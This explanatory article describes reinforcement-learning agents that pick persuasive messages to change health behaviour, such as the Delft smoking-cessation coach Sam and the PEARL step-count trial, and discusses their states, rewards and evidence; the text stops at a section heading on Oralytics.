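# Reinforcement-learning agents that persuade people to change their health behaviour

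## What a learning persuasion agent is

A persuasion agent is a program that chooses messages or conversational moves to change what a person does. In health care, its makers usually want people to smoke less, exercise more, eat better or cope with stress. A learning persuasion agent also records what people do after each message and uses this to choose later messages. It learns through reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them.

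The best-tested agents of this kind do not converse with users. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial called PEARL with 13,463 Fitbit users, in which the agent only sent one short phone notification a day. The evidence for conversational agents is weaker, because most tests have measured something small, such as the effort users say they put into a writing exercise, or have used simulated users instead of real ones. Conversational agents are still easier to explain, because each step of their work is visible in the chat.

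### One session with Sam

Sam is a text-based virtual coach for smokers, built at Delft University of Technology. In *Addressing people’s current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022) invited daily smokers who were considering or preparing to quit to hold five conversations with Sam, each lasting five to eight minutes and conducted mostly by clicking buttons. Sam proposed small preparatory activities, such as listing and ranking one's reasons for stopping, but did not ask anyone to quit. In *Psychology-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situated Virtual Coaching in Smoking Cessation*, Albers (2025) gives an ethical reason for this, which is that an untried algorithm might support people badly and could cause a relapse during a real quit attempt.

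In one of the conversations that Albers reproduces in part, the user picks "tired" from a list of moods, and Sam asks about the previous activity, which was to think of ways around whatever made exercise difficult. The user rates the effort at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and explains that time was short, but that doing the activity had felt great. Sam then introduces a new activity, drawn at random from a pool of 24, and asks whether the user knows why it is important, feels able to do it and wants to do it.

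Sam tries to persuade the user only after these questions. It has five options: cite experts, mention that most people think the activity helps, remind the user of their commitment to quitting, ask for an if-then plan, or add nothing. Sam asked another user, whose activity was to record daily exercise, for a plan, and the user typed a loose note about using a phone. Sam asked again for the if-then form, and the user replied with a plan to record the exercise when relaxing with a drink. At the start of the next session, two to five days later, Sam asks how much effort the user put into the activity.

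### The learning loop

In RL, the agent is the program that makes the choice, here the part of Sam that picks the appeal. (The activity is drawn at random.) The state is the information the agent has about the person when it chooses, which for Sam is three yes-or-no facts derived from the person's answers. An action is an option the agent can choose, including adding no appeal. The reward is the number the agent learns to maximize. Sam's reward comes from the effort rating, which is a proxy outcome, meaning something easy to measure soon that stands in for lasting health behaviour.

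A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state. Under one policy that Albers and colleagues computed, the agent cites experts to users who think the activity is a good idea but feel less able than average to do it and are less sure why it is important. It adds no persuasion for users who feel able to do the activity and know why it is important, but are less convinced than average that it is a good idea. The Delft researchers did not write these pairings in advance but derived them from logged data, meaning recorded states, actions, rewards and next states from earlier users.

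A learning agent observes a state, acts, waits for the reward, observes the new state and adjusts its policy, and in principle it repeats this loop indefinitely. In the Delft experiment, the agent, Sam, chose its appeals at random in the first two sessions. The researchers then computed the policies once, using one record from each of the 516 people who finished the second session, and froze them. A smoker in session four therefore got a message based on what those participants had done after session one, and that smoker's own later effort ratings had no effect on it. PEARL's designers retrained its model every week on all the notifications sent so far in the learning group, and each user's recent step counts entered the state every day.

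Sam's random start is an example of exploration, which means choosing an action that is not known to be best in order to learn its effect. Some people receive a weaker message so that later messages can be stronger, but an agent that never explores may settle on a message that only looked good early on by luck. It may also miss changes in how well each message works. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, point out that standard algorithms assume each action's average reward stays constant over time, which is typically not true in behaviour-change programmes. PEARL's agent made a share of its choices at random throughout the study, while Sam's explored only at the start.

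### Choosing for now or for later

Agents also differ in whether they consider how an action affects later states. A contextual bandit picks the best action for the present state and ignores these later effects. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them has to play them to find out which pays best, and "contextual" means that the answer may depend on the situation. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice in which an action affects both the present reward and the next state.

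Albers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a woman who wants to be more active but owns no running shoes. A coach can urge her to go for a walk, which she will probably do, or tell her how to buy shoes, which produces little exercise this week but makes every later appeal to go running more likely to work. Suppose the walking message leads to an effort of 6 now and 6 next time, and the shoe message to 4 now and 9 next time. A bandit compares only the immediate rewards, 6 and 4, and chooses the walking message. An agent that plans with an MDP compares Q-values, each of which is the expected total of present and discounted future rewards after taking an action in a state. Sam's designers discounted each further step by a factor of 0.85 because early failures might drive people away. With these invented effort scores and that discount, the walking message totals 6 + 0.85 × 6 = 11.1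 and the shoe message 4 + 0.85 × 9 = 11.65, so the agent chooses the shoe message.

The Delft experiment compared these ideas by randomly assigning the smokers to four versions of the algorithm after session two. The simplest sent everybody the appeal with the best average record, the reminder of their commitment. The second chose the best appeal for the user's state, as a contextual bandit does, and the third used Q-values. The fourth and most elaborate also gave extra weight to records from people with a similar personality and a similar readiness to exercise. Reported effort differed only slightly between the versions.

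Looking ahead requires more data, because the agent has to estimate which state each action leads to as well as the reward it brings. Sam's eight possible states and five actions make 40 combinations, so 516 records leave about 13 for each. From those 13, the agent must also estimate how often the person ends up in each of the eight states next. That is one reason to prefer a bandit. Lee and colleagues chose one for PEARL partly because it needs less computation and partly because it suits rapid changes in a user's circumstances. Albers, who calls the forward-looking approach "full RL", notes that only a small share of the RL studies in a recent review of health behaviour change used it.

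### Fixed rules, reminders and chatbots

A user may be unable to tell whether a learning agent or a fixed rule picked a message. In PEARL, all three messaging groups drew on the same library of about 155 notifications, and only the method of selection differed. In the rule-based group, users rated six possible barriers to exercise in a questionnaire on the first day, and the program sent more messages about whatever scored worst. Someone who scored 2 out of 5 on planning and 4 on social support would get planning messages three times as often as social ones. The ratio would be the same on day 60 as on day 1, whether or not the planning messages had ever led that person to exercise. In another group, the program picked messages at random.

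A system can personalise its messages without learning. *Adaptive persuasive systems*, an early experiment with text messages to reduce snacking, matched each message to the recipient's score on a questionnaire about susceptibility to different kinds of influence. Perfect Fit, the Dutch research project to which Sam belongs, has tried both rules and RL. *Targeting Key Risk Factors for Cardiovascular Disease in At-Risk Individuals* (Versluis, Penfornis and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's RL work and its rules, which were taken from behaviour theories and from experts. Rules need no data from earlier users and a clinician can read them, but a mistaken rule stays wrong until somebody rewrites it.

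A reminder service is simpler still. The ordinary Fitbit app already sends automatic prompts to be active, and PEARL's notifications came on top of these. Such a service sends a prompt when a condition is met and doesn't choose among appeals, so there is no choice for an algorithm to improve. A small change can turn a reminder service into a persuasion agent. In *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, Kaptein and van Halteren (2012) started with emails that reminded owners of a wearable activity monitor to upload their data. They wrote versions using six principles of influence, including authority, scarcity and consensus, and the system chose among them for each owner based on whether that person had uploaded data after earlier emails.

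Learning persuasion agents are most likely to be confused with general chatbots, which many people now use. A large language model can be a capable health coach. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPTCoach, which follows the counselling method known as motivational interviewing, and Bloom, an app that presents the same coach as a bee named Beebo. Users credited Beebo with finding flexible alternatives when their exercise plans fell through. A coach can do this by adapting to what a person has just typed, without any record of which conversational moves led earlier users to exercise more. A coach without such a record is not a learning persuasion agent in the sense used here. Developers commonly use RL to train language models, but the reward usually reflects how people rate an answer or whether a task was done correctly. It seldom depends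 on what the user does later, such as going for a walk the next day.

The two designs can also be combined. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, a 2026 field study, included a hybrid in which a bandit picks one of four behaviour-change techniques, such as describing the gains from exercise or the losses from skipping it, and a language model then words the message for the individual. The language model is instructed not to switch techniques, and only the bandit learns what works.

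### Where the idea came from

In *Captology*, Fogg (1997) named the study of computers that persuade, forming the word from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies". Fogg's *Persuasive Computers* (1998) supplied the definitions. Persuasion, for Fogg, requires an intent to change attitudes or behaviour, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Machines have no intentions, so a persuasive computer's intent comes from the people who design it, give it to others or adopt it for themselves. This definition still fits a learning agent, although its designers have less direct control over what it says. One of Fogg's examples was a CD-ROM character that praised children for eating vegetables, using messages its designers had chosen. The designers of a learning agent set the reward and the list of options, and the algorithm chooses the message.

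According to *Toward personalized persuasive social robots for behavior change in healthcare*, most persuasive health technology treated its users alike for years. The case against this came partly from work on persuasion profiles, which estimate how well each kind of appeal works on a particular person. Kaptein and van Halteren cite earlier findings that an appeal to authority raises compliance on average but can backfire for up to 35% of people. They also distinguish the means of persuasion from its end. The same appeal to experts can be used to sell a book or to get someone running, so a profile of how a person responds to it isn't tied to one goal.

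Their method uses simple statistics to build a profile. Suppose a screen urges visitors to use a building's revolving door, which keeps the heat in, instead of the sliding door beside it. A message citing experts works on 70% of visitors, but one visitor has complied only 3 times out of 10. Ten observations are too few to rely on alone, so the system combines them with the general rate. If the general rate counts for as much as ten observations, the estimate is (3 + 10 × 0.7) / (10 + 10), or 50%, and the visitor's own record counts for more with every further visit. In a six-month trial with 1,129 users of the activity monitor, Kaptein and van Halteren found that adapting the emails in a similar way made them more effective. Success meant that a user uploaded data, not that they moved more. In *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues (2015) later described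 two ways to obtain a profile, by questionnaire or from observed behaviour, the second of which leads towards RL.

The other strand came from smartphones and wearables. A just-in-time adaptive intervention uses continuous monitoring to fit support to a person's changing needs and circumstances, so it must repeatedly decide what to send each user and when. In one of the early studies to use RL for these decisions, Hochberg, Yom-Tov and their colleagues used a contextual bandit to choose messages for adults with type 2 diabetes. *Machine Learning Methods to Personalize Persuasive Strategies in mHealth Interventions*, a review of the field, reports that physical activity in this pilot rose among people who got the learned messages and fell among those who got unpersonalised ones. Later trials such as HeartSteps and DIAMANTE also targeted physical activity. According to Lee and colleagues, the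 studies before PEARL enrolled tens to hundreds of people, and many of these studies paid their participants. *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*, a more recent study from the Delft group, describes the effects of adaptive persuasion on behaviour as typically small.

Researchers have moved from bandits towards agents that plan several steps ahead. *A digital twin-based comparative reinforcement learning framework for personalized behavioral recommendation* describes this shift and a weakness of the newer work, which often relies on old records or on simplified simulations of the people it is meant to help.

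## Persuasive strategies as the agent's actions

Developers of a learning agent have to turn each broad idea about persuasion, such as many people's respect for experts, into an action that a program can carry out in any session with any user. Psychologists and designers have proposed many such ideas. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a taxonomy of 26 behaviour change techniques and a design framework with 28 principles, some of which critics consider duplicates. The paper's own review of 39 robot studies identified 24 strategies. The Delft researchers gave Sam only five actions, all of which had to work in a text chat with one person, without sensors or other users.

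### Sam's five actions

Three of the five come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who sorted the ways people win each other's agreement into six principles: authority, commitment, consensus, liking, reciprocity and scarcity. Sam uses the first three. To write the messages, Albers and colleagues took healthy-eating messages that other researchers had validated and removed everything about food, which left templates with gaps for the activity and its benefit. *Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2023) quotes an authority template that starts with "Experts recommend" and then names the activity and what it is good for. The same template works for any of Sam's 24 activities.

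The table fills in the actions for one activity, ranking one's reasons for quitting. The examples adapt the wording of Sam's messages and reminders.

| Action | Example message | What Sam asks the user to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Experts recommend ranking your reasons for quitting to strengthen your motivation. | Name other experts they trust who would agree |
| Consensus | People in your situation would tell you that ranking your reasons helps. | Explain how people like them would agree |
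| Commitment | Ranking your reasons fits your decision to quit smoking. | Explain how the activity matches that decision |
| Action planning | Make a plan: "If (situation), then I will rank my reasons." | Type the plan into the chat |
| No persuasion | None | Nothing |

In action planning, the user picks a situation, such as sitting down with a morning coffee, to serve as the cue for doing the activity. Action planning has a different origin from Cialdini's principles and, unlike them, gives the user no reason to do the activity. Albers and colleagues still count it as persuasion in a broad sense, because a plan can affect motivation indirectly.

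A user who types a plan has evidently read the request, but users can click past a sentence about experts without taking it in. The reflective questions in the last column are meant to prevent this. They are based on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion which predicts that when people think hard about a message, the resulting attitudes last longer, stand up better to counterarguments and have more influence on later thinking and behaviour. Sam prints the appeal in bold for the same reason and repeats it in the reminder after the session. The questions also leave part of the argument to the user, who names the experts that Sam's template leaves unnamed.

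Each action therefore combines several features. If smokers try harder after an authority message than after no persuasion, the cause could be the mention of experts, the bold type, the question or the extra line in the reminder, and Sam's data are not enough to separate their effects.

It is also uncertain how much the choice among the five actions matters. Albers and colleagues simulated 100 successive attempts using all 2,366 records from the study. The reward ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for average effort. Always choosing the best action led to a mean reward of 0.17, against 0.02 for an even mixture and −0.13 for always choosing the worst. The simulation probably overstates the gap, because the researchers used the same records to find the best actions and to simulate their effects. Among real smokers in session three, average effort under the four versions of the algorithm differed by at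 most 0.29 points out of 10.

### Barriers, frames and goals

Designers can also divide the options using COM-B, the theory behind most of the questions Sam asks. According to COM-B, behaviour depends on capability (such as knowledge and skills), opportunity (such as support from other people) and motivation. Designers can write a set of messages for each of these that may be missing. A person who does not know how to stretch gets instructions, one who keeps forgetting gets a reminder, and one who sees no point in stretching gets a reason to do it. PEARL's messages about planning or social support follow a similar logic.

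A category of this kind already indicates whom it suits, so a fixed rule can match it to people, and a learning agent is worth using only if it outperforms that rule. Cialdini's principles give less guidance. Designers can't tell from the principle of authority, for example, whether it will work better on a confident smoker or a doubtful one, so they have to find out from data.

A third approach varies how a message presents consequences. *Applying Psychology of Persuasion to Conversational Agents through Reinforcement Learning* (Di Massimo, Carfora and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent for healthy eating with four types of message. A gain message might tell people that eating vegetables will give them more energy, and a non-gain message might tell them that they will miss out on that energy if they don't. A loss message would tell them that skipping vegetables causes tiredness, and a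 non-loss message that eating vegetables prevents it. All four can carry much the same information, which makes them easier to compare than, for example, an appeal to experts and a request for a plan.

Di Massimo's agent can also ask questions, which count as actions. Eight are about the user's attitude to healthy eating and eight are about self-efficacy (users' confidence in their ability to eat healthily), bringing the total to 20 actions. Sam asks everyone the same set of questions, whereas Di Massimo's agent has to decide whether another answer would improve its choice of message enough to justify the delay.

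Di Massimo and colleagues estimated the messages' effects using questionnaires from 442 people in four groups, each of which had received one type of message. They left the original experiment's control group out of the model, so their agent cannot learn whether any of its messages is better than no message. They had not yet tested the agent on users. *Dialogue management in conversational agents through psychology of persuasion and machine learning* (Carfora, Di Massimo and colleagues, 2020) later explored whether a search method that uses neural networks could produce complete policies for such an agent.

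Some agents choose what to ask for instead of how to ask. In 2024 work by Dierikx and colleagues, a virtual coach and its user agree on a daily step goal, and RL personalises the coach's opening proposal. *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies* cites this work as an example of planning ahead. Goals are practical as actions because they are ordered. Someone's response to a goal of 7,000 steps helps predict their response to 7,500, whereas their response to an authority message is little help in predicting their response to a consensus message.

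The right goal also depends on the person. The walking coach in *Designing an AI Health Coach and Studying its Utility* (2019) estimates each trainee's aerobic capability and revises the estimate based on how the trainee does on the goals. Participants used it daily on their own phones for six weeks. Švihrová and colleagues also argue for leaving some of the choice to the user, because people are more likely to keep up a behaviour when they feel it is their own decision.

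### Choosing the activity

Sam's data gave the Delft group a reason to look at the activities people were asked to do. Among smokers given the version with the highest effort in session three, those who found their activities involving put in 2.84 points more effort than those who did not, about ten times the largest difference between the versions. However, people rated their involvement only after the last session, so those who had worked hard may have thought better of the activities for that reason.

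In *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*, Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman built an agent that chooses which activities to propose. Experts and smokers may disagree about which activities are useful. Smokers do not necessarily believe that exercise helps people quit, for example. An agent that follows only the experts may therefore propose activities that smokers will not bother to do, but if it follows only the smokers' views, it may never teach them some of what they need.

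The researchers collected 44 preparatory activities, such as keeping a positive diary or picturing the quit attempt as a fight. They showed four smoking-cessation experts three activities at a time and asked how two of them resembled each other and differed from the third in the competencies they build. The experts named the groups they had formed and rated all 44 activities against each name. Statistical analysis of the ratings produced six competencies, including practical skills and insight into personal weaknesses. The same exercise with smokers produced nine, including self-efficacy and awareness of one's smoking patterns.

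The agent's reward combines the two views. It multiplies an activity's contribution to the experts' six competencies by the effort the smoker reports, so an activity the smoker ignores gives no reward. Contributions to a competency stop counting once it is full. The agent can also choose one of nine persuasive activities, each meant to convince the smoker that one of the smokers' competencies is useful for quitting. These give no reward themselves and increase the agent's reward only if the smoker later tries harder at another activity.

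A coach called Mel gave 542 smokers random activities over up to five sessions. In a simulation of 1,000 smokers based on these data, the full model had built 91% of the experts' competencies after five activities, compared with 54% for random choice. A version that used only the smokers' beliefs and energy reached 56%, and one that used only the experts' competencies reached 76%. Using both without planning ahead gave 89%, so almost all of the gain came from combining the two. These percentages come from the model's own formula, which converts four experts' ratings and the smokers' expected effort into competencies. Nobody tested whether a smoker had acquired any of these competencies.

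The persuasive activities achieved little, and none of the learned policies ever selected persuasion. Smokers rated the usefulness of each competency from −10 to 10, and the average rating rose by 0.17 to 1.39 points after the matching activity. The effect sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.45 standard deviations, and the analysis did not compare these smokers with others who had received a different activity.

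The design of the model partly explains this. It recorded a belief only as above or below average, so a shift of half a point would often leave the state unchanged. It also kept only two of the nine beliefs and left out the two that changed most, which concerned the negative outcomes of smoking and people's own smoking patterns. Persuasion might have proved useful in a more detailed model. Based on the present evidence, the researchers suggest that a coach may do better to pick from the activities people already find useful than to argue for the others.

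### How much one label should cover

A longer list of actions needs more data. Sam's designers used a statistical rule of thumb that called for 76 records per action, or 380 for five actions. By the same rule, Mel's 53 activities would need 4,028 records, but the study collected 1,710. The researchers therefore sorted the 44 preparatory activities into five clusters and predicted effort for each cluster. Together with the nine persuasive activities, this left 14 options, which would need 1,064 records.

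Pooling messages under one strategy reduces the data an agent needs, but it can hide differences between the messages. If an agent has two authority messages, one might raise effort by a point while the other lowers it by a point because it sounds bossy. If the agent sends them equally often, authority will appear to have no effect, and the agent will drop a message that works. The templates for Sam's commitment action could differ in this way. Some refer to the user's decision to quit, and others to a decision to become somebody who has quit. A smoker might accept the first and find the second presumptuous. Xu and colleagues define a behaviour change technique as an irreducible component of an intervention, and few of the labels that agents use would meet that definition.

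The best appeal probably also depends on the activity the coach is asking for. Albers and colleagues compared policies learned from both kinds of preparatory activity with policies learned from one kind alone, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the version that planned ahead, kappa was 0.36 when the single kind was smoking and 0.49 when it was exercise. But two policies learned from different samples of the same kind of data reached only 0.54 to 0.57, so sampling error accounts for much of the disagreement.

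Whatever the strategies are called, the agent should also have the option of using no persuasion. Without it, an agent can rank its messages but cannot learn that all of them do harm. In the version of Sam that worked as a contextual bandit, the policy used no persuasion in three of the eight states. One of these covered smokers who wanted to do the activity and thought they could, but did not feel part of a group doing such things. This may be chance, since there were only about 13 records for each combination of state and action, but a willing person plausibly needs no argument. Sam still proposes an activity in these cases and sends a reminder later. An app that interrupts people on their phones also needs the option of sending nothing at all.

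### When a language model writes the message

Sam's templates limit the messages that the action "authority" can produce. If a language model writes the message, as in the hybrid system that pairs one with a bandit, the chosen action becomes an instruction to the model, and the text can differ for every user. It can mention the user's own children or working hours, which could not be written into a template in advance.

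When a language model writes the messages, the learning is harder to interpret, because the algorithm credits the reward to the label it picked. A model told to cite experts may add that most smokers enjoy the exercise, and the algorithm then credits authority with the combined effect of authority and consensus. If the developers switch to a newer model that writes differently, the old records describe an action that the agent no longer takes. Generated messages also create a safety problem, because nobody can read them all in advance, and a language model may invent the expert advice it cites. Sam's activity texts, by contrast, were read by a smoking-cessation expert before the study.

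Developers can reduce the first problem by storing each message and labelling its content. Researchers already do this with human counsellors' unscripted conversations. Labelling takes judgement, and the results are easy to misread.

### Three techniques linked to quitting

*Three Chat Techniques Drive Smoking Cessation Success* (Yesil, November 2026) reported on one such study and advised software teams to build their tools around its findings. The original paper, *Behavior Change Techniques Associated With Abstinence in a Chat-Based Smoking Cessation Intervention* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), makes a weaker claim. It analysed WhatsApp conversations between human counsellors and smokers in Hong Kong, from a trial that recruited in 2017. Of the 624 smokers offered the chats, 230 replied at least once. Two coders noted which techniques appeared in each conversation and found 35 in total.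 Their agreement, again measured by kappa, ranged from 0.6 to 1.0 depending on the technique.

Four machine-learning methods then searched for the techniques that best predicted abstinence, which the researchers confirmed with breath and saliva tests. They kept the three techniques that at least three of the methods selected: rewards for having stopped, information about withdrawal symptoms, and information about the consequences of smoking and quitting. The paper lists only rewards as meeting this threshold at both three and six months. After adjustment for differences such as nicotine dependence and intention to quit, smokers whose conversations contained rewards were 6.0 times as likely to be abstinent at six months. The ratios for the other two were 2.7 and 2.9. Yesil gives 7.9 for rewards, the ratio before adjustment.

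The largest ratio is also the hardest to interpret, because a counsellor can reward someone for stopping only after that person has stopped. Imagine 100 smokers, of whom 20 stop in the first month, and a counsellor who congratulates only those 20. If 10 of the 20 are still abstinent at six months, and 4 of the other 80, then abstinence is ten times as common among the people who received praise (50% against 5%). The ratio would be the same if the praise had no effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the technique "inherently reactive".

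Information about withdrawal may raise a similar problem, because smokers are most likely to ask about symptoms when they have begun to quit or are about to. The attempt to quit would then be a confounder, which Švihrová and colleagues define as a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Adjusting for what smokers said at the start of the trial cannot remove this confounding, because the attempt came later. When Li and colleagues also adjusted for the number of other techniques in each conversation, the link between withdrawal information and abstinence at six months was no longer statistically significant.

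The logs cannot be used to evaluate some techniques. All 230 conversations contained rapport-building and reflective listening, so the researchers had no comparison group and removed both from the analysis. No counsellor tried to strengthen a smoker's identity as an ex-smoker. Testing a technique requires using it with some people and withholding it from similar people, for reasons unrelated to their progress. Li and colleagues suggest trials that repeatedly randomise which technique a smoker receives. Sam's first two sessions randomised its five actions in this way, with self-reported effort as the outcome.

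## What the agent observes and what it is rewarded for

The designers' choice of state and reward limits what an agent can learn. Sam, for example, asks about the user's mood, but mood is not part of the state. The agent therefore could not learn that one of its appeals works badly on tired people, however much data it had.

### From ten questions to eight states

In each session, Sam asked ten questions to establish the user's state. Albers and colleagues took seven of them from a COM-B questionnaire. They added one about self-efficacy, because earlier research had linked it to which health messages work, and two about whether users saw themselves as smokers and as physically active people.

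Ten answers on five-point scales can combine in almost 10 million ways. An agent that kept a separate estimate for each combination would almost never see the same one twice. The researchers coded each answer as 1 if it was at or above the group's average and 0 if it was below. That still left 1,024 possible states, or 5,120 combinations of state and action, and the researchers had 516 records to learn from. They then kept only three of the ten answers, which gave eight states.

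Both steps discard information. If the average answer to a question is 3.6, a smoker who answers 3 gets the same code as one who answers 1, and the opposite code from one who answers 4. The code also depends on the group's average, so a fairly keen person in a very keen group is coded as unwilling.

The researchers chose the three features by adapting an older method called the G-algorithm. It adds one feature at a time, each time picking the one with the largest difference between people coded 1 and people coded 0. They measured this difference in average reward for the contextual-bandit version of Sam and in Q-values for the versions that planned ahead. In 2023 they repeated the selection with all the records from the study, leaving out the two identity questions.

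| Records used | Basis of the choice | Features kept |
|---|---|---|
| 516 | Average reward | Wanting to do the activity; feeling part of a group that does such things; thinking one can do it |
| 516 | Q-values | Thinking the activity is a good thing; thinking one can do it; knowing why it is important |
| 2,366 | Q-values | Wanting to do the activity; having prompts or reminders to do it; feeling a need to do it |

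The last two rows share no features, although the method was much the same and all six features were available both times. The answers may overlap so much that several sets of three features work about equally well. In any case, the choice of features is weak evidence about which beliefs matter most to smokers.

A small state also means fewer questions for the user. Albers and colleagues point out that people already tend to abandon health apps and are more likely to do so if an app asks many questions. With three features, a finished app would need to ask only three questions per session.

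### Changing states and stable traits

A smoker's willingness to do an activity can change within days, but personality hardly changes. If traits were enough to predict how people respond, a coach would need to ask about them only once. The 2023 analysis tested whether they are enough, using 2,366 records from 671 smokers. Before the first session, the researchers measured 31 characteristics, including age, smoking habits, personality and stage of change (how ready someone is to adopt a behaviour). After the last session, they also asked participants how involving they had found the activities.

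They predicted each smoker's rewards, which range from −1 to 1, from the records of all the other smokers and measured the average error. The error was 0.41 with the three changing features and 0.45 with the three best characteristics, which were stage of change for physical activity, conscientiousness and smoking status. When involvement was added to the candidates, the error with the best three characteristics fell to 0.43. The difference between 0.41 and 0.45 was statistically credible, but the difference between 0.41 and 0.43 was not.

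These differences are small. An error of 0.41 equals about two points on the 0-to-10 effort scale, and relying on traits adds only about 0.2 points. Knowing the state helped most at the extremes. The mean reward was −0.52 for smokers who were below average on all three features and 0.25 for those at or above average on all three. In states where effort was close to average, knowing the state was not clearly better than knowing only which appeal Sam had used.

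Albers and colleagues suggest that a predictor works better the closer it is to the behaviour. For example, wanting to do a particular activity is closer to doing it than being conscientious in general is. Involvement is also fairly close, but the involvement ratings came too late for Sam to use, so they propose asking people to rate some sample activities in advance. They also tried 68 ways of combining states with information about how similar people were, and even the best gave no credible improvement over states alone.

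The current state also helped to predict the next one, mainly because people tended to stay where they were. In three of the eight states, "no change" was the best prediction. These were the best state and two in which people put in little effort. The researchers then simulated a coach that always used the best appeal, starting with equal numbers of people in each state. After 20 steps, 63% were in the best state and 7% were in the worst. The simulation assumes that people respond to the twentieth appeal as they did to the first few.

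None of this shows that the state helps an agent choose between appeals. Suppose willing smokers report an effort of 7 and unwilling smokers an effort of 3, whichever appeal they get. Willingness then predicts effort very well but is useless for choosing an appeal. A personality trait, on the other hand, might barely predict effort and still determine whether citing experts works better than asking for a plan. The analysis measured how well the state predicts effort, and the method for selecting features also favours those that separate high effort from low.

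### States from sensors

An agent can get its state from sensors without asking the user anything. PEARL's agent used age, gender and 20 survey answers from the start of the study, but most of the information that changed from day to day came from the Fitbit. Lee and colleagues list the average and trend of the past week's steps, how regularly the person walked, the day of the week and the share of step data that was missing. Their model predicted rewards with decision trees, which split people on whichever variables improve the prediction, so it did not need records for every combination of variables. PEARL also had far more data than Sam.

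Another design uses very few variables but keeps them as numbers. Oralytics is an app for dental patients given an electric toothbrush with sensors. An hour before each of the patient's two usual brushing times, an RL agent decides whether to send a prompt. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agent estimates the benefit of a prompt from four variables: whether it is morning or evening, how well the person brushed over the past week, how often they received prompts in that week, and whether they opened the app the day before. The model is linear, so each variable raises or lowers the estimate in proportion to its value.

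PEARL and Oralytics include recent messages in the state, but Sam does not, so it cannot learn whether a third appeal to experts in a row works worse than the first. Albers and colleagues acknowledge that repetition could weaken an appeal, or strengthen a plan by reinforcing the link between the situation and the activity.

Sensor data can also arrive late or fail to arrive. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) explains that the brushing data and app data in Oralytics both came from systems outside the RL algorithm's control. The server drew up a new schedule of prompts every morning, but a phone collected it only when the user opened the app. Until then, the phone followed the last schedule it had. Someone who had not opened the app for a week could therefore get prompts based on week-old information, and good timing probably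 matters most for people who ignore the app.

### Sam's reward: reported effort

The researchers converted each effort rating, from 0 ("Nothing") to 10 ("Extremely strong"), into a reward by comparing it with the average rating:

- Below-average effort: reward = −1 + effort / average
- Above-average effort: reward = 1 − (10 − effort) / (10 − average)

Average effort gives a reward of 0. On the first activity the average was about 5.5, so an effort of 8 gives a reward of 1 − 2/4.5, or about 0.56, and an effort of 3 gives −1 + 3/5.5, or about −0.45.

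With this average, each point of effort above 5.5 adds 0.22 to the reward and each point below it subtracts 0.18, so the formula slightly favours appeals after which people's effort varies more. If half the users report 8 after an appeal and half report 3, the average reward is 0.05, compared with zero if everybody reports 5.5, even though the mean effort is the same in both cases.

Comparing each rating with the group's average creates a larger problem, because a smoker who rates every activity at 8 produces a reward of 0.56 whichever appeal Sam uses. Random assignment spreads such smokers across the appeals in the long run, but with only about 13 records per combination of state and action, two or three such smokers can make an appeal look effective.

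Albers and colleagues wanted people to stop smoking, but they rewarded the agent for the effort people put into preparatory activities. Earlier research supported the idea that doing such activities thoroughly makes people better prepared to quit, and that being prepared helps them stay abstinent. The researchers also considered rewarding abstinence directly, but it can take months or years to learn whether someone has stayed off cigarettes, and other events, such as a cancer diagnosis, may affect the result in the meantime. Measuring how prepared someone is to quit would be quicker, but it would take several more questions because the activities prepare people in different ways.

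### PEARL's reward: steps compared with one's own past

PEARL's reward compares people with themselves. Lee and colleagues counted a user's steps in the 24 hours after a notification and compared them with that user's average from the month before the study, for the same time of day and the same kind of day (weekday or weekend):

reward = (steps − usual steps) / usual steps

For someone who usually walks 2,000 steps, 1,000 extra steps earn 0.5. For someone who usually walks 10,000, the same 1,000 steps earn 0.1, and it would take 5,000 extra steps to earn 0.5. The formula thus gives more weight to improvements among the least active people, who probably have the most to gain. (PEARL itself analysed only people who averaged fewer than 8,000 steps.)

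The trial's main outcome, however, was the change in average daily steps, which counts everyone's steps equally. One message might add 300 steps for a person who walks 2,000 and none for a person who walks 7,000, while a second adds 700 steps for the more active person and none for the other. The first would earn a total reward of 0.15 and the second 0.10, although the second produces more than twice as many steps. If the agent can tell the two people apart, it can send each of them the message that works, and there is no conflict. The choice of formula matters when the agent has to send both people the same message.

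The agent can receive a positive reward even when its message had no effect. PEARL's control group got no notifications but walked about 390 more steps a day in the first month than before the study, which would be a reward of about 0.07. A general rise need not distort the ranking of messages, since it affects all of them. But all 12 of the agent's actions sent a message, so it had no days without one for comparison.

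PEARL's reward formula divides by the person's usual steps, so rewards vary more for people who usually walk little. A person's steps before the study would then help to predict the reward even if every notification had the same effect. This may also help explain why three fixed characteristics (steps before the study, weight and age) had the most influence on PEARL's model, ahead of the previous day's steps. The result may not contradict the Delft finding that changing states predict better than traits.

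Users could also give each notification a thumbs up or down. Lee and colleagues included these ratings in the state but not in the reward, so a notification counted as a success if the user walked after it, even if they had disliked it.

### Oralytics: charging the agent for interruptions

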